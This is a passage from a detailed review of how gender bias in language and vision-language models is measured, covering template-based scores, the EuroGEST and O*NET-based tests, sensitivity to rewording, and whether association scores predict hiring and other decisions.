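| Empathy | +2.49 | +0.07 | +0.99 |
| Serenity | +1.95 | −0.32 | +0.47 |
| Emotional stability | +2.50 | +0.28 | +1.01 |
| Openness | +1.69 | −0.22 | +0.35 |

An empathy word multiplied the odds of a male word by about 12 in the plain templates but by only 1.07 in the templates with "personality", so the combined score of +0.99 doesn't describe either kind of template well.

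One possible reason is that "my ___ possesses a ___ personality" is clearly about someone's character even in the baseline, where the trait is hidden. Revealing the adjective therefore adds less information than it does in "my ___ is ___". If so, the plain templates partly measure the effect of mentioning personality at all, which would fit the male lean that BERT-large had on every group.

The regression does not fully deal with this problem. It adjusts for each template by raising or lowering the scores of male and female words by the same amount, so it does not allow the gap between them to differ between templates. In BERT-large, that gap ranged from almost nothing to more than 2. The estimated gap may therefore look more certain than it is, and a seventh template could give quite a different result.

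### Testing named stereotypes

Another approach is to start from specific stereotypes and write sentences for each one. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) does this for English and 29 other European languages. It builds on an earlier dataset called GEST, whose creators consulted gender experts and wrote 3,565 sentences about 16 stereotypes. The sentences, such as "I am emotional" and "I started my own company when I was 18", are in the first person and do not reveal the speaker's gender in English.

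To test an English sentence, the researchers add "he said" or "she said" and compare the probabilities of the two versions. Some languages mark the speaker's gender in the sentence itself. In Slovak, for example, "I am emotional" is "Som emotívny" for a man and "Som emotívna" for a woman, so the researchers can compare the two directly. Rowe and colleagues translated the sentences by machine and discarded those with low estimated quality, which left about 71,000. Professional translators checked a sample from each language and scored the translations 90.8 out of 100 on average, though the Maltese ones were worse.

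The score for a sentence is the masculine version's share of the probability:

$$r = \frac{m}{m+f}$$

Here *m* and *f* are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the masculine and feminine versions. An *r* of 0.5 means that both versions are equally likely under the model. Because *m* and *f* are averaged over all the tokens, *r* is usually close to 0.5. If "he" is three times as likely as "she" and nothing else differs, *r* is about 0.53 for a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.51 for one of 20. A stereotype tested with longer sentences could therefore look weaker than it is.

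Rowe and colleagues then average the scores for each stereotype and divide the average for the stereotypes about men by the average for those about women. A ratio above 1 means that the model matches the stereotypes overall. They don't treat an average above 0.5 as a stereotype, because many models favour masculine forms by default. This preference raises both averages and may bring their ratio closer to 1, but it can't produce a ratio above 1 on its own. The ratio therefore has a clear advantage over counting how many adjectives lean male.

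The study tested 24 language models from six families, all of which predict text from left to right. In all 24, the stereotypes about men had higher masculine scores than those about women. Of the 16 individual stereotypes, 13 appeared consistently.

| | Consistent with the stereotype | Neutral or reversed in most languages |
|---|---|---|
| Women are | Emotional and irrational; gentle, kind and submissive; empathetic and caring; neat and diligent; social; beautiful | Weak |
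| Men are | Tough and rough; self-confident; professional; rational; leaders; childish; strong | Providers; sexual |

The strongest associations were of women with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and of men with being leaders, strong, tough and professional. Most of these are compliments. The MIT page lists "Attractive", "Empathetic" and "Neat" as positive, along with "Leaderly" and "Strong", so a single percentage for the positive list would combine traits associated with women and traits associated with men. The models did not generally follow three of the 16 stereotypes, including "Women are weak", one of the plainest insults among them.

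Sentences about men being sexual leaned feminine, which Rowe and colleagues attribute to the way writers sexualise women. The results also differed between languages. In Slovenian, for instance, the three models they compared most closely did link weakness with women.

Larger models followed the stereotypes more strongly, within the Qwen 2.5 family and in the others. Further training to follow instructions did not reliably weaken the stereotypes, and some models had stronger ones afterwards. Rowe and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at learning patterns in text, including those about gender. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

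### When the two approaches disagree

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, a left-to-right model from Meta. In a small additional test of the model with their positive traits, Shrestha and colleagues found no significant difference between male and female words. The gaps were between 0.04 and 0.09 and hardly varied between trait groups. Rowe and colleagues found that the model followed gender stereotypes.

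The choice of positive traits can't fully explain this, because the nine groups include both communal and agentic words. A sentence about starting a company at 18 may suggest a stereotype more strongly than the single word "independent" does. Shrestha's team also used many uncommon gendered words, which could hide a small effect, and required results to be statistically significant. Rowe's team reported average scores without a significance test, so some of their smaller differences may be unreliable. However, the same pattern across 24 models and many languages is unlikely to be due to chance.

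Shrestha and colleagues did find a different gap in Llama. Sentences with newer gender-neutral pronouns, such as "xe" and "ze", fitted the model's predictions much less well than sentences with male or female words, whatever the trait. The researchers suggest this is because models have difficulty with these pronouns in general. *EuroGEST* could not have detected this gap because its sentences cover only men and women.

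A list of named stereotypes also limits researchers to testing the ones they thought to include. None of the 16 covers the belief that women scheme behind the scenes, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their choice may reflect English-speaking cultures more than others. By contrast, a broad list of adjectives such as the MIT one contains hundreds of traits that nobody selected for their link to gender, so the scores for individual words could reveal unexpected associations if researchers publish them.

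Researchers can avoid a fixed list of test words by classifying text that the model writes. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared persuasive messages that models wrote for women and for men. The messages for women were more emotional, polite and communal, and those for men were more direct and agentic. A count of favourable and unfavourable words could easily miss this difference, since neither politeness nor directness is a fault.

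*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) examined how models that process both images and text describe characters in relationships. All but one used a higher proportion of warm descriptions for female characters. The exception, Google's Gemini, used a higher proportion for male characters, perhaps because of efforts to avoid stereotypes. If warm descriptions counted simply as positive words, most of these models would appear biased in favour of women, and Gemini in favour of men.

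## What does a list of job skills measure?

The skills on a list determine what it measures. The list in the 2019 test consisted of software and similar technology, so its male-leaning share of 84.0% shows how BERT responded to product names and is weak evidence about whether BERT links men with competence. A list of general skills, such as planning or listening, could test that link more directly.

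### Two kinds of skill in O*NET

The US Department of Labor sponsors O*NET, a free database that describes what people do in each of 1,016 occupations and what the work requires. It covers skills in several files, only one of which is about technology.

| O*NET file | Examples of entries |
|---|---|
| Software skills | MongoDB, Adobe Acrobat Reader |
| Essential skills | Active listening, writing |
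| Transferable skills | Persuasion, negotiation |
| Knowledge | Transportation, law and government |
| Abilities | Deductive reasoning, static strength |

Kurita and colleagues used the software file, which was called "Technology Skills" until May 2026, according to O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026). The new name is clearer, because the entries are programs rather than things a person is good at. For database administrators, O*NET's *Technology Skills* includes the popular database MongoDB, the obscure Embarcadero Technologies DBArtisan, and generic entries such as "Index tuning software".

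O*NET either lists a program for an occupation or leaves it out, but it rates each general skill for almost every occupation, by its importance and the level the job requires. For farm equipment mechanics, for example, eight analysts gave active listening an average importance of 3.12 out of 5 and negotiation 2.00.

### Jobs or rows?

Kurita and colleagues describe their file as having 17,649 unique skills for 27,660 jobs, but 27,660 is almost certainly the number of rows, each of which pairs one occupation with one product. O*NET's classification had only 1,110 occupations at the time. The next release had 27,858 rows, and O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* gives 197 updated technology skills for it. Subtracting those 197 leaves 27,661, one more than the number in the paper.

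The count of unique skills may be too high. In the May 2026 release, 176 widely used products account for more than 11,500 of the 31,821 rows, or about 36%. If such products made up the same share of the earlier file, they would leave about 17,700 rows for about 17,500 other names. Almost every other product would then be listed for only one occupation, which seems unlikely for entries as general as "Database design software". If the list contained repeats, products that many occupations use counted more than once towards the 84.0%.

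### What a product name can stand for

Some recruitment systems match candidates to jobs by comparing skills, so a model that linked databases with men could put women at a disadvantage. "She can do MongoDB" suggests that she has technical skills, but the list also includes Adobe Acrobat Reader, which most people use just to open a document. If BERT linked men with technical competence, database systems, which take training, should lean male more strongly than Acrobat Reader. A single percentage for the whole list can't show whether they did.

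The score for a program may also reflect who uses it at work. Most human resources workers in the United States are women, so a program for managing staff records could lean female whatever the model associates with women's abilities. O*NET's software file has no data on gender, but a researcher could combine it with labour statistics to estimate the share of women among a product's users:

$$\text{women}(p) = \frac{\sum_o n_o w_o}{\sum_o n_o}$$

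The sums run over the occupations that O*NET links to product *p*, where $n_o$ is the number of people in an occupation and $w_o$ is the share of them who are women. Suppose O*NET links a program to one occupation with 100,000 workers, 80% of them women, and another with 300,000 workers, 20% of them women. The estimate is 140,000 women out of 400,000 workers, or 35%. This assumes that people in both occupations are equally likely to use the program, which may be wrong. For a program that nearly every office uses, such as Excel, the estimate would be close to the share of women among office workers.

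A third possibility is that the score depends on how rare the name is. BERT's training text probably mentions MongoDB occasionally and DBArtisan hardly ever. The fragments of an unfamiliar name may indicate little more than that it belongs to a company or a piece of technology. Thousands of obscure products could then get male-leaning scores for the same reason, so the list would contain far fewer independent observations than entries.

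Invented product names would be a useful control. If about 84% of them also leaned male, researchers could explain the result without considering what the real programs are for. They could also compare common and rare products used by people in the same occupations.

The awkward template adds to the difficulty, especially because O*NET's older files often put the company's name before the product's, which produces sentences like "she can do Adobe Systems Adobe AfterEffects". A template such as "[TARGET] knows how to use [ATTRIBUTE]" would suit the list better.

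### Choosing between Andrew and Shirley

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hire Me or Not?*, used O*NET's general skills, knowledge and abilities instead of its product names. They selected 62 occupations and gave each one 15 attributes, five of each type. From these they built 73,500 prompts about pairs of people with male and female names. For an accountant, with Shirley and Andrew as the pair, the procedure is:

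1. Ask whether Shirley has each attribute, such as active listening, and then ask the same about Andrew.
2. List the attributes that the model gave each person, and ask whether that person is qualified to be an accountant.
3. Ask who is more qualified. The options are Shirley, Andrew and "unknown".
4. Ask who was an accountant, with "both" and "neither" as additional options.

Zhang and colleagues calculate two scores from the answers. "Confirmation" is the share of pairs in which the person the model chooses in step 3 is one it called qualified in step 2. "Consistency" is the share in which the model gives the same answer in steps 3 and 4. They treat low confirmation or high consistency as a sign of bias.

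These definitions penalise caution. A model that always answered "unknown" in steps 3 and 4 would get the worst possible result, 0 for confirmation and 1 for consistency, although it never favoured anyone. The two scores also don't show which gender a model favours.

The researchers looked at cases where the model called neither person qualified but chose one of them anyway. They subtracted the share of pairs in which it chose the man this way from the share in which it chose the woman, so a positive score means the model favoured women.

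| Occupation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Film director | +0.53 | +0.32 |
| Doctor | +0.32 | +0.38 |
| Driver | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Athlete | −0.40 | +0.36 |
| Pilot | −0.66 | +0.20 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo followed stereotypes for some jobs, such as pilot and mechanic, but strongly favoured women as politicians (+0.84) and senators (+0.82). GPT-4o mini favoured women in every occupation where its score was at least 0.2 in either direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have introduced a new bias against men. Llama 2 70B Chat was also trained on human feedback, but showed much smaller differences, between −0.13 and +0.09.

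The preferences appeared under fairly artificial conditions. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never answered "unknown" in step 3, but it answered "neither" 82% of the time in step 4. The extra options may have caused this change, or the new question may have, since being more qualified for a job is different from having held it. The templates for both steps also put the woman's attributes before the man's. If all the prompts kept that order, a model that tended to choose the first person described would appear to favour women.

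O*NET's attributes can also be too general to distinguish one job from another. Active listening is among the top five skills for accountants, butchers, janitors and lawyers, and engineers and astronauts have the same 15 attributes. Attributes this general are little help in choosing an accountant, but their generality is an advantage in a test of competence, because a skill that nearly every job requires is less likely to be a proxy for one occupation.

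The answers in step 1 would be the most relevant evidence about skills. They could show, for instance, whether a model attributes mathematical knowledge to Andrew more often than to Shirley. In its scores, the study uses these answers only as background for the later choice between the two people.

### Judging skills from a photograph

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) directly tests the link between gender and skills in 22 vision-language assistants, models that answer questions about images. The researchers collected 5,000 photographs of adults, balanced between women and men, and left out images that showed what job someone did. They asked the models questions such as "Can this person work under pressure?", with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the options.

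The researchers found the skills by searching a collection of résumés for common phrases containing "ability to". They kept 21 skills that nobody could judge from a photograph, such as meeting deadlines and learning quickly, so "unsure" is the only justified answer. Across all the study's questions, including those about traits and occupations, the model families chose "unsure" only 9% to 31% of the time on average.

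For each skill, the researchers compared the average probability of "yes" for photographs of men and of women.

| More strongly linked to women | More strongly linked to men |
|---|---|
| Communicate effectively | Lead |
| Maintain consistency | Work under pressure |
| Multitask | |
| Effectively plan | |
| Follow protocols | |

The paper is inconsistent about how many skills the models associated with women. The results section says five of the 21, but the introduction says most of them. The main chart shows only the five strongest associations with each gender, so the real number may be higher than five.

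The results fit poorly with the usual division between agency and communion. The researchers class multitasking, planning and consistency as agentic, yet the models linked all three with women. The researchers also found that the models did not link "work independently" with men, as people do.

All 21 skills are favourable, so the models' lean towards women may have little to do with competence. In the same study, the models linked negative adjectives such as "arrogant" and "stubborn" with men and tended to link positive ones with women. A general tendency to describe women more favourably could explain both results. It would not explain why the models linked "lead" and "work under pressure" more with men, so these two skills are better evidence of a stereotype.

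A model could count as biased on a skill even if the gap between women and men was small. The researchers required the gap to be significant at p < 0.001, and with 500 photographs of each gender, about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough. The photographs may also differ in ways other than gender. Removing images of people at work helps, but if the women smiled more often, for example, a model could respond to the smiles.

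The researchers also tried to reduce the bias in five of the models by training them to give "yes" and "no" equal probabilities. Among skills left out of this training, the average share with a significant gender gap fell from 48% to 18%. This is a useful reduction, but the models' scores also fell by 14% to 24% on three of four general tests of image understanding and rose on the fourth.

Both this study and *Hire Me or Not?* tested models from 2024 or earlier. They are useful examples of how to test skills, but their figures are not reliable estimates for the assistants of late 2026.

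### Which lists bear on competence?

With better controls, the software list could show whether a model links particular technologies with men, but it doesn't measure a general stereotype about competence. O*NET's general skills and the skills from résumés are better suited to that, because they describe what a person can do in many jobs. A researcher who uses them still needs a way to separate an association with competence from a general preference for one gender.

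One way to test whether a model links men with greater mathematical ability is to vary the difficulty of the task. A researcher could use O*NET's descriptions of different levels of each skill to write pairs of sentences such as "[TARGET] can add up a bill" and "[TARGET] can build a statistical model". A general male lean would raise both scores by about the same amount, but a link between men and greater ability should make the harder task lean male more strongly. With invented scores of +0.5 for the bill and +0.9 for the statistical model, the relevant result would be the difference of 0.4. The researcher would still have to check whether the harder task leans male more strongly only because it belongs to jobs that more men do.

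Calling the result a stereotype would also require evidence that people share the belief, but the polls that Eagly and colleagues combined show more people seeing the sexes as equally competent. A skills test is therefore more promising for studying specific beliefs, such as that men are better leaders, than beliefs about competence in general.

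## Do the scores hold when the wording changes, and do they predict behaviour?

Bias scores based on a single template can change drastically when the template is reworded, even if its meaning hardly changes. In a 2022 test of the model RoBERTa, the share of positive adjectives that leaned male was 6% with one wording and 67% with another. In most studies, the scores are also poor predictors of how a model behaves in an application. They predict behaviour better when the test and the application use the same words and involve the same kind of choice.

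### Rewording "she is honest"

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, repeated the 2019 test of personality traits on RoBERTa. They wrote four variants of the original template, "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", by hand, and a small group of language-processing experts reviewed them. For each template, they calculated the male-leaning share from the log probability bias scores.

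| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE] | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE] | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of the four variants | 52.5% | 55.3% |

To produce these averages, the other two variants ("tends to be" and "is prone to being") must have given about 69% for positive traits and 74% for negative ones.

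Changing "is" to "was" in the template switches RoBERTa from linking most traits with women to linking most with men. The choice of model matters just as much. With the "is" template, BERT linked about 80% of both kinds of trait with men.

In each row of the table, though, the positive and negative shares are less than 5 points apart. The rewording seems to have moved almost the whole list together, which could happen if it mainly changed the baseline. Confirming this would require the probabilities of "he" and "she" with the trait hidden, not just the percentages. Still, the percentages suggest that comparing two lists within a template is safer than counting how many entries of one list lean male.

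The variants are not exact paraphrases. "She is prone to being honest" sounds odd, because "prone to" usually introduces something bad. This objection applies less to the change from "is" to "was", which alone tripled the male-leaning share.

Using more templates helps, but a study may need many. The standard deviation across the four variants was about 35 percentage points for positive traits. If those four are typical, the average over *n* templates has a standard error of about 35/√*n* points, so reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 50 templates. Most studies use far fewer. Shrestha and colleagues used six, and found that the word "personality" changed some of their results almost completely.

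Seshadri and colleagues found similar problems in versions of RoBERTa that they had trained for particular tasks. For sentiment analysis, which classifies a text as positive or negative, they took seven templates from an existing bias test, such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION]", and wrote 40 variants. Thirteen of the 40 led to a different conclusion about gender than the original template did. Nine of those 13 lost a significant difference in favour of men, three gained one, and one switched to favouring women. A result can lose significance after a small change, so most of these cases are less serious than a reversal.

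Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If the first is "An accountant bought a car" and the second is "A woman bought a car", the right answer is that the first neither implies nor rules out the second. The researchers compared how often the model gave this neutral answer for female and male words. Putting the sentences in the passive voice reversed the gap, from −0.114 to +0.175.

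### Other words, other measures

Changing the word lists can also change the scores. According to Seshadri and colleagues, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected the lists used in earlier bias studies and found that the results were unstable and depended heavily on the choice of list.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) points out that an earlier Spanish version of the WEAT translated the English word lists too literally. It kept names such as "Amy", which are uncommon in Spanish and suggest a high social class. Nearly all its nouns for science and the arts, such as "ciencia" (science) and "escultura" (sculpture), were grammatically feminine. Spanish words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test partly measured grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of these nouns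 with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica".

Different measures can also disagree about the same model. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), by Delobelle and colleagues, compared bias measures for BERT-like models. According to Seshadri and colleagues, it found that results often disagreed between templates and between ways of extracting vectors. As noted earlier, the WEAT result for careers and families in one version of BERT changed sign with the choice of vector, and *Mind Your Bias*, the 2022 review by Husse and Spitz, found that minor design decisions affected results.

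All these findings concern models from about 2018 to 2020, mostly BERT and related models. They are direct evidence about the 2019 test's method, but they can't show how unstable a different test would be on a 2026 model.

### A weak link to pronoun resolution

A noisy score could still be useful if it predicted a model's behaviour. Kurita and colleagues checked this with pronoun resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They used 8,908 pronoun-name pairs from Wikipedia. Each passage mentions two people and contains an ambiguous pronoun, which may refer to either person or to neither.

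A small classifier used BERT's vectors for the pronoun and the two names. Its training data had 1,000 pronouns of each gender.

| Pronouns | Actually refer to neither person | Average probability the model gave to "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Female | 9.8% | 13.9% |

The model was significantly more likely to leave a pronoun unlinked to any name when the pronoun was female (p = 0.007), although slightly fewer female pronouns than male ones actually referred to none of the names. Kurita and colleagues attribute this difference to BERT, because the training data were balanced by gender.

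They then looked for a connection with their bias score, in three steps:

1. Extract 20 topics from the passages with a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together.
2. Score each topic by adding up the log probability bias scores of its 15 most prominent words, weighted by their importance. The template was "[TARGET] are interested in [ATTRIBUTE]", with "men" and "women" as targets.
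3. Score each passage by adding up the scores of its topics, weighted by how much of each topic it contains.

The model was generally more likely to treat a female pronoun, such as "she", as referring to nobody when the passage's topic leaned more strongly male. The Spearman correlation between the passage scores and this probability was 0.207, where 1 would mean that both ranked the passages in the same order.

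A correlation of 0.207 is weak, although the paper's introduction calls this "highly correlated". Its square is 0.043, so one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Suppose someone picks two passages at random and guesses that "she" is more likely to go unattached in the one with the more male-leaning topic. If both quantities follow bell curves, the guess is right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

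The p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ means that the true correlation is very unlikely to be zero, but it does not measure how strong the correlation is. With about 1,000 passages, even a correlation of 0.07 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

It's also uncertain whether the association caused the errors. Passages on male-leaning topics may mention more men, or be harder to follow for some other reason. Calculating the same correlation for male pronouns would be a simple check. If "he" also went unattached more often in these passages, the topic would be the likelier explanation. Kurita and colleagues don't report this figure. They also calculated the 0.207 correlation on the passages they had used to train the classifier, so the relationship could differ on new text.

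### Raising and lowering the bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied prediction more systematically, by changing the bias of word vectors on purpose. If association scores predict bias in applications, vectors with a higher score should produce a more biased application. Their experiments repeated the following procedure:

1. Train a set of word vectors and measure its bias with the WEAT.
2. Build an application on the vectors and measure how its performance differs between groups.
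3. Make the vectors more or less biased, and repeat both measurements.
4. Calculate the correlation between the WEAT results and the performance gaps.

They changed the bias in two ways. One was to remove some stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", from the training text. The other was to move the finished vectors, for instance by pushing "she" and "housekeeper" further apart. They used the vectors for pronoun resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. For each application, they measured the gaps in precision (how many of the system's positive answers are right) and recall (how many of the real cases it finds).

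Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation held in all conditions. Most conditions showed no correlation, some showed a positive one, and some showed a negative one. The clearest positive correlation was a moderate one for pronoun resolution with word2vec, a common kind of word vector. It disappeared with fastText, another common kind, which builds each vector partly from fragments of the word. For English hate speech, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they edited the training text.

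This is stronger evidence than a single correlation across passages because the researchers changed the bias and observed the effect on the application. But they tested the WEAT on vectors that stay the same in every sentence, not the log probability bias score on BERT. They argue that a more complicated model is unlikely to make the relationship clearer, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

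### When the test and the task share words

Pronoun resolution may have given the clearest result because its WinoBias test sentences and many of the WEAT's career words are both about jobs. The words used to detect hate speech have much less to do with careers. A low correlation could therefore mean the two measurements captured different biases.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) tested this explanation by taking the WEAT's words from the application tests. The correlation with WinoBias was then moderate to high, but there was still little or none with hate speech, so mismatched words explain part of the earlier result. Even where the correlation is good, a developer who relies on the WEAT could miss a real bias, because vectors with a WEAT result of 0 still produced a gap of around 0.1 in F1 score on WinoBias.

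*Choose Your Lenses* (2022), by Orgad and Belinkov, re-examined an earlier finding that one measure of a model's internal gender bias correlated strongly with several measures of bias in an application. The earlier work had used the same dataset for both kinds of measure. When Orgad and Belinkov calculated the internal measure on WinoBias instead, the correlation almost disappeared. The internal measure then accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias (*r*² = 0.025).

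Delobelle and colleagues also found mixed results when they trained five language models on BiasInBios, a collection of biographies from which a model predicts each person's occupation. Tan and Celis's variant of the WEAT correlated strongly with bias on this task, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

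This makes it doubtful that one score from the 2019 lists could work for every use. A score from a list of county job titles might predict how a model treats those titles in a similar sentence, but not how it ranks real CVs.

### Ben, Julia and two workshops

Newer chat models pass many older bias tests, often by declining to choose. When a question about two people didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time, according to Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They asked whether such models still make stereotypical associations when a task doesn't look like a test of bias.

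Their word test needs only a prompt, so it works on models whose probabilities and vectors are not public. The prompt gives a model two words for groups, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of other words. The model has to write one of the two beside each word on the list. For school subjects, the score is:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{boy, science})}{N(\text{boy})} + \frac{N(\text{girl, humanities})}{N(\text{girl})} - 1$$

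Here *N*(boy, science) is the number of science words the model paired with "boy", and *N*(boy) is the total number of words it paired with "boy". In one example, GPT-4 paired "boy" with five science subjects and two humanities subjects, and "girl" with two science subjects and five humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Unlike the male-leaning share, this score doesn't count a general male lean as a stereotype about science. A model that wrote "boy" beside most of the words, in equal proportions for science and the humanities, would score 0.

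Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average the models followed 19 of them. The gender results for science, careers and power were moderate, and all eight models linked boys with science.

The researchers also wrote a decision task for each stereotype. In the careers task, a model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 more often assigned the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben. The decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word associations.

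To see whether one result predicted the other, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a discriminatory decision changed with the word score. When the score rose by 1, for example from perfectly balanced to completely stereotypical, the odds were 2.68 times as high (b = 0.986, 95% confidence interval 0.753 to 1.219). If the chance of a discriminatory decision was 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1. This estimate covers all four social categories, not gender alone, and the relationship was stronger in some than in others.

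This is a much clearer link than the 0.207 of the 2019 study, but the design favours it in two ways. First, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decision task closely mirrors the word test, which may limit what it reveals about real decisions. Second, the model makes its decision just after writing its word pairs. If it has put "Ben" beside "office" and "Julia" beside "wedding", it may continue the pattern. Separate conversations would avoid this, but the researchers could no longer pair each word score directly with a decision.

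GPT-4's answers were also less biased when the prompt described only one person and asked for a yes or no. It largely favoured female students studying science (91%, compared with 100% for the humanities). The choice between Julia and Ben forces the model to assign the wedding workshop to one of them, although nothing in the prompt makes either person better suited to it.

Bai and colleagues also compared their word test with a WEAT on vectors from OpenAI. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. Averaging removes much of the noise, which is a reason to trust a score for a whole stereotype more than a score from one prompt. GPT-4's own vectors were not available, so they used vectors from separate OpenAI models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

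### The same test with reasoning switched on

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test with and without these steps, using the 15 stereotypes that had given the most consistent results. Three of the 15 were about gender.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
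|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Only the reductions for GPT and Claude were significant. The link between gender and careers was among the stereotypes that reasoning weakened most. The GPT result compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The Claude result is more convincing because it compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

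One explanation is that reasoning makes a model rely less on all the associations it has learned from text. To test this, Apsel and Jones used neutral words that usually appear near positive words, such as "restore", or near negative ones, such as "cause". Reasoning did not significantly change the scores for these words. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning instead brings out values that companies train into their models, and that these values cover race and gender but not neutral words like "restore".

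Scores can change depending on whether reasoning is on, as well as with the wording and the word list. A published score for "Claude" therefore means little unless readers are told whether reasoning was on. Apsel and Jones also caution that a lower score might reflect less bias or only a better answer on this test, and they did not measure decisions.

### Strong associations and equal decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measures associations and decisions separately in eight more recent models. The study is about social class in Chile, not gender, but it also tests whether associations predict decisions. Some Chilean surnames are typical of the elite, and others are common throughout the population.

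In the association test, a model read a person's surname and had to divide 100 points between possible backgrounds for them, such as more and less prestigious universities. In the decision test, it scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, in otherwise identical profiles.

| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect of an elite surname on decisions (standard deviations) |
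|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between the two measurements was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.8, which is compatible with almost any relationship. The results for individual models are more informative, because Gemini and Claude associated elite surnames very strongly with high status, yet the surnames made practically no difference to their decisions.

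The contrast with Bai's results may come from the information in the prompts. Abdullah X's profiles contained four kinds of relevant evidence about each candidate, so a model had better evidence than a surname. Ben and Julia's profiles gave no reason to prefer either of them for management. A model might rely on an association mainly when it has to choose and has nothing else to base the choice on. If that also holds for gender, a word test would predict decisions made with little information better than decisions about a full job application.

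### An internal score for expertise

A model may also have an internal bias that doesn't appear in its answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for this in three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B).

They first wrote sentences typical of experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and of novices ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). A model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called activations. Subtracting the average activations for the novice sentences from those for the expert sentences gives a direction, **e**, that should correspond to expertise. The expertise score of a new text is the distance its activations **h** extend along that direction:

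$$E = \mathbf{h} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{e}}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert}$$

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers added it to a model's activations while the model was answering questions. The answers became harder to read, with longer words and sentences. When the researchers subtracted the direction instead, the answers became simpler.

They then asked each model 2,000 work-related questions that ended with a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer". They compared the expertise score with the reading level of the answers for each group.

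The paper gives conflicting accounts of its results on gender. According to the main text, the expertise score varies with gender and race while the reading level largely does not, but the caption of the results figure lists no significant differences by gender or race. These statements may refer to different levels of detail. In an appendix, gender differences in the expertise score vary widely between professions and models. If some of these differences favour men and others favour women, they could cancel out in the average. The safest reading is that the study found no consistent overall gender gap in either the expertise score or the reading level.

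Fuentes and Mueller give exact figures for a second experiment, in which they took 111 CVs for an IT job, changed the names to suggest a Black or White woman or man, and asked the models whether to hire each candidate. The table averages the results for Black and White names.

| Model | Hiring rate, women | Hiring rate, men | Expertise score, women | Expertise score, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47.8% | 49.1% | 34.93 | 35.06 |
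| Gemma 2 9B | 77.5% | 79.3% | 67.19 | 67.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly by gender. The main text nevertheless concludes that the internal signals differ between demographic groups even when hiring does not. The figures in the appendix do not support that conclusion for gender.

They don't rule out a small bias either. For Gemma 2 2B, the confidence interval for each group's hiring rate is about ±9 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a gap of 3 or 4 points. In that model, men's expertise scores were about 0.13 higher than women's, and accepted candidates' scores were only 0.23 higher than those of rejected ones. Every CV appeared with both male and female names, so comparing each CV's results under the two sets of names could give a more sensitive test from the same data.

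## Do recent models link gender to pay?

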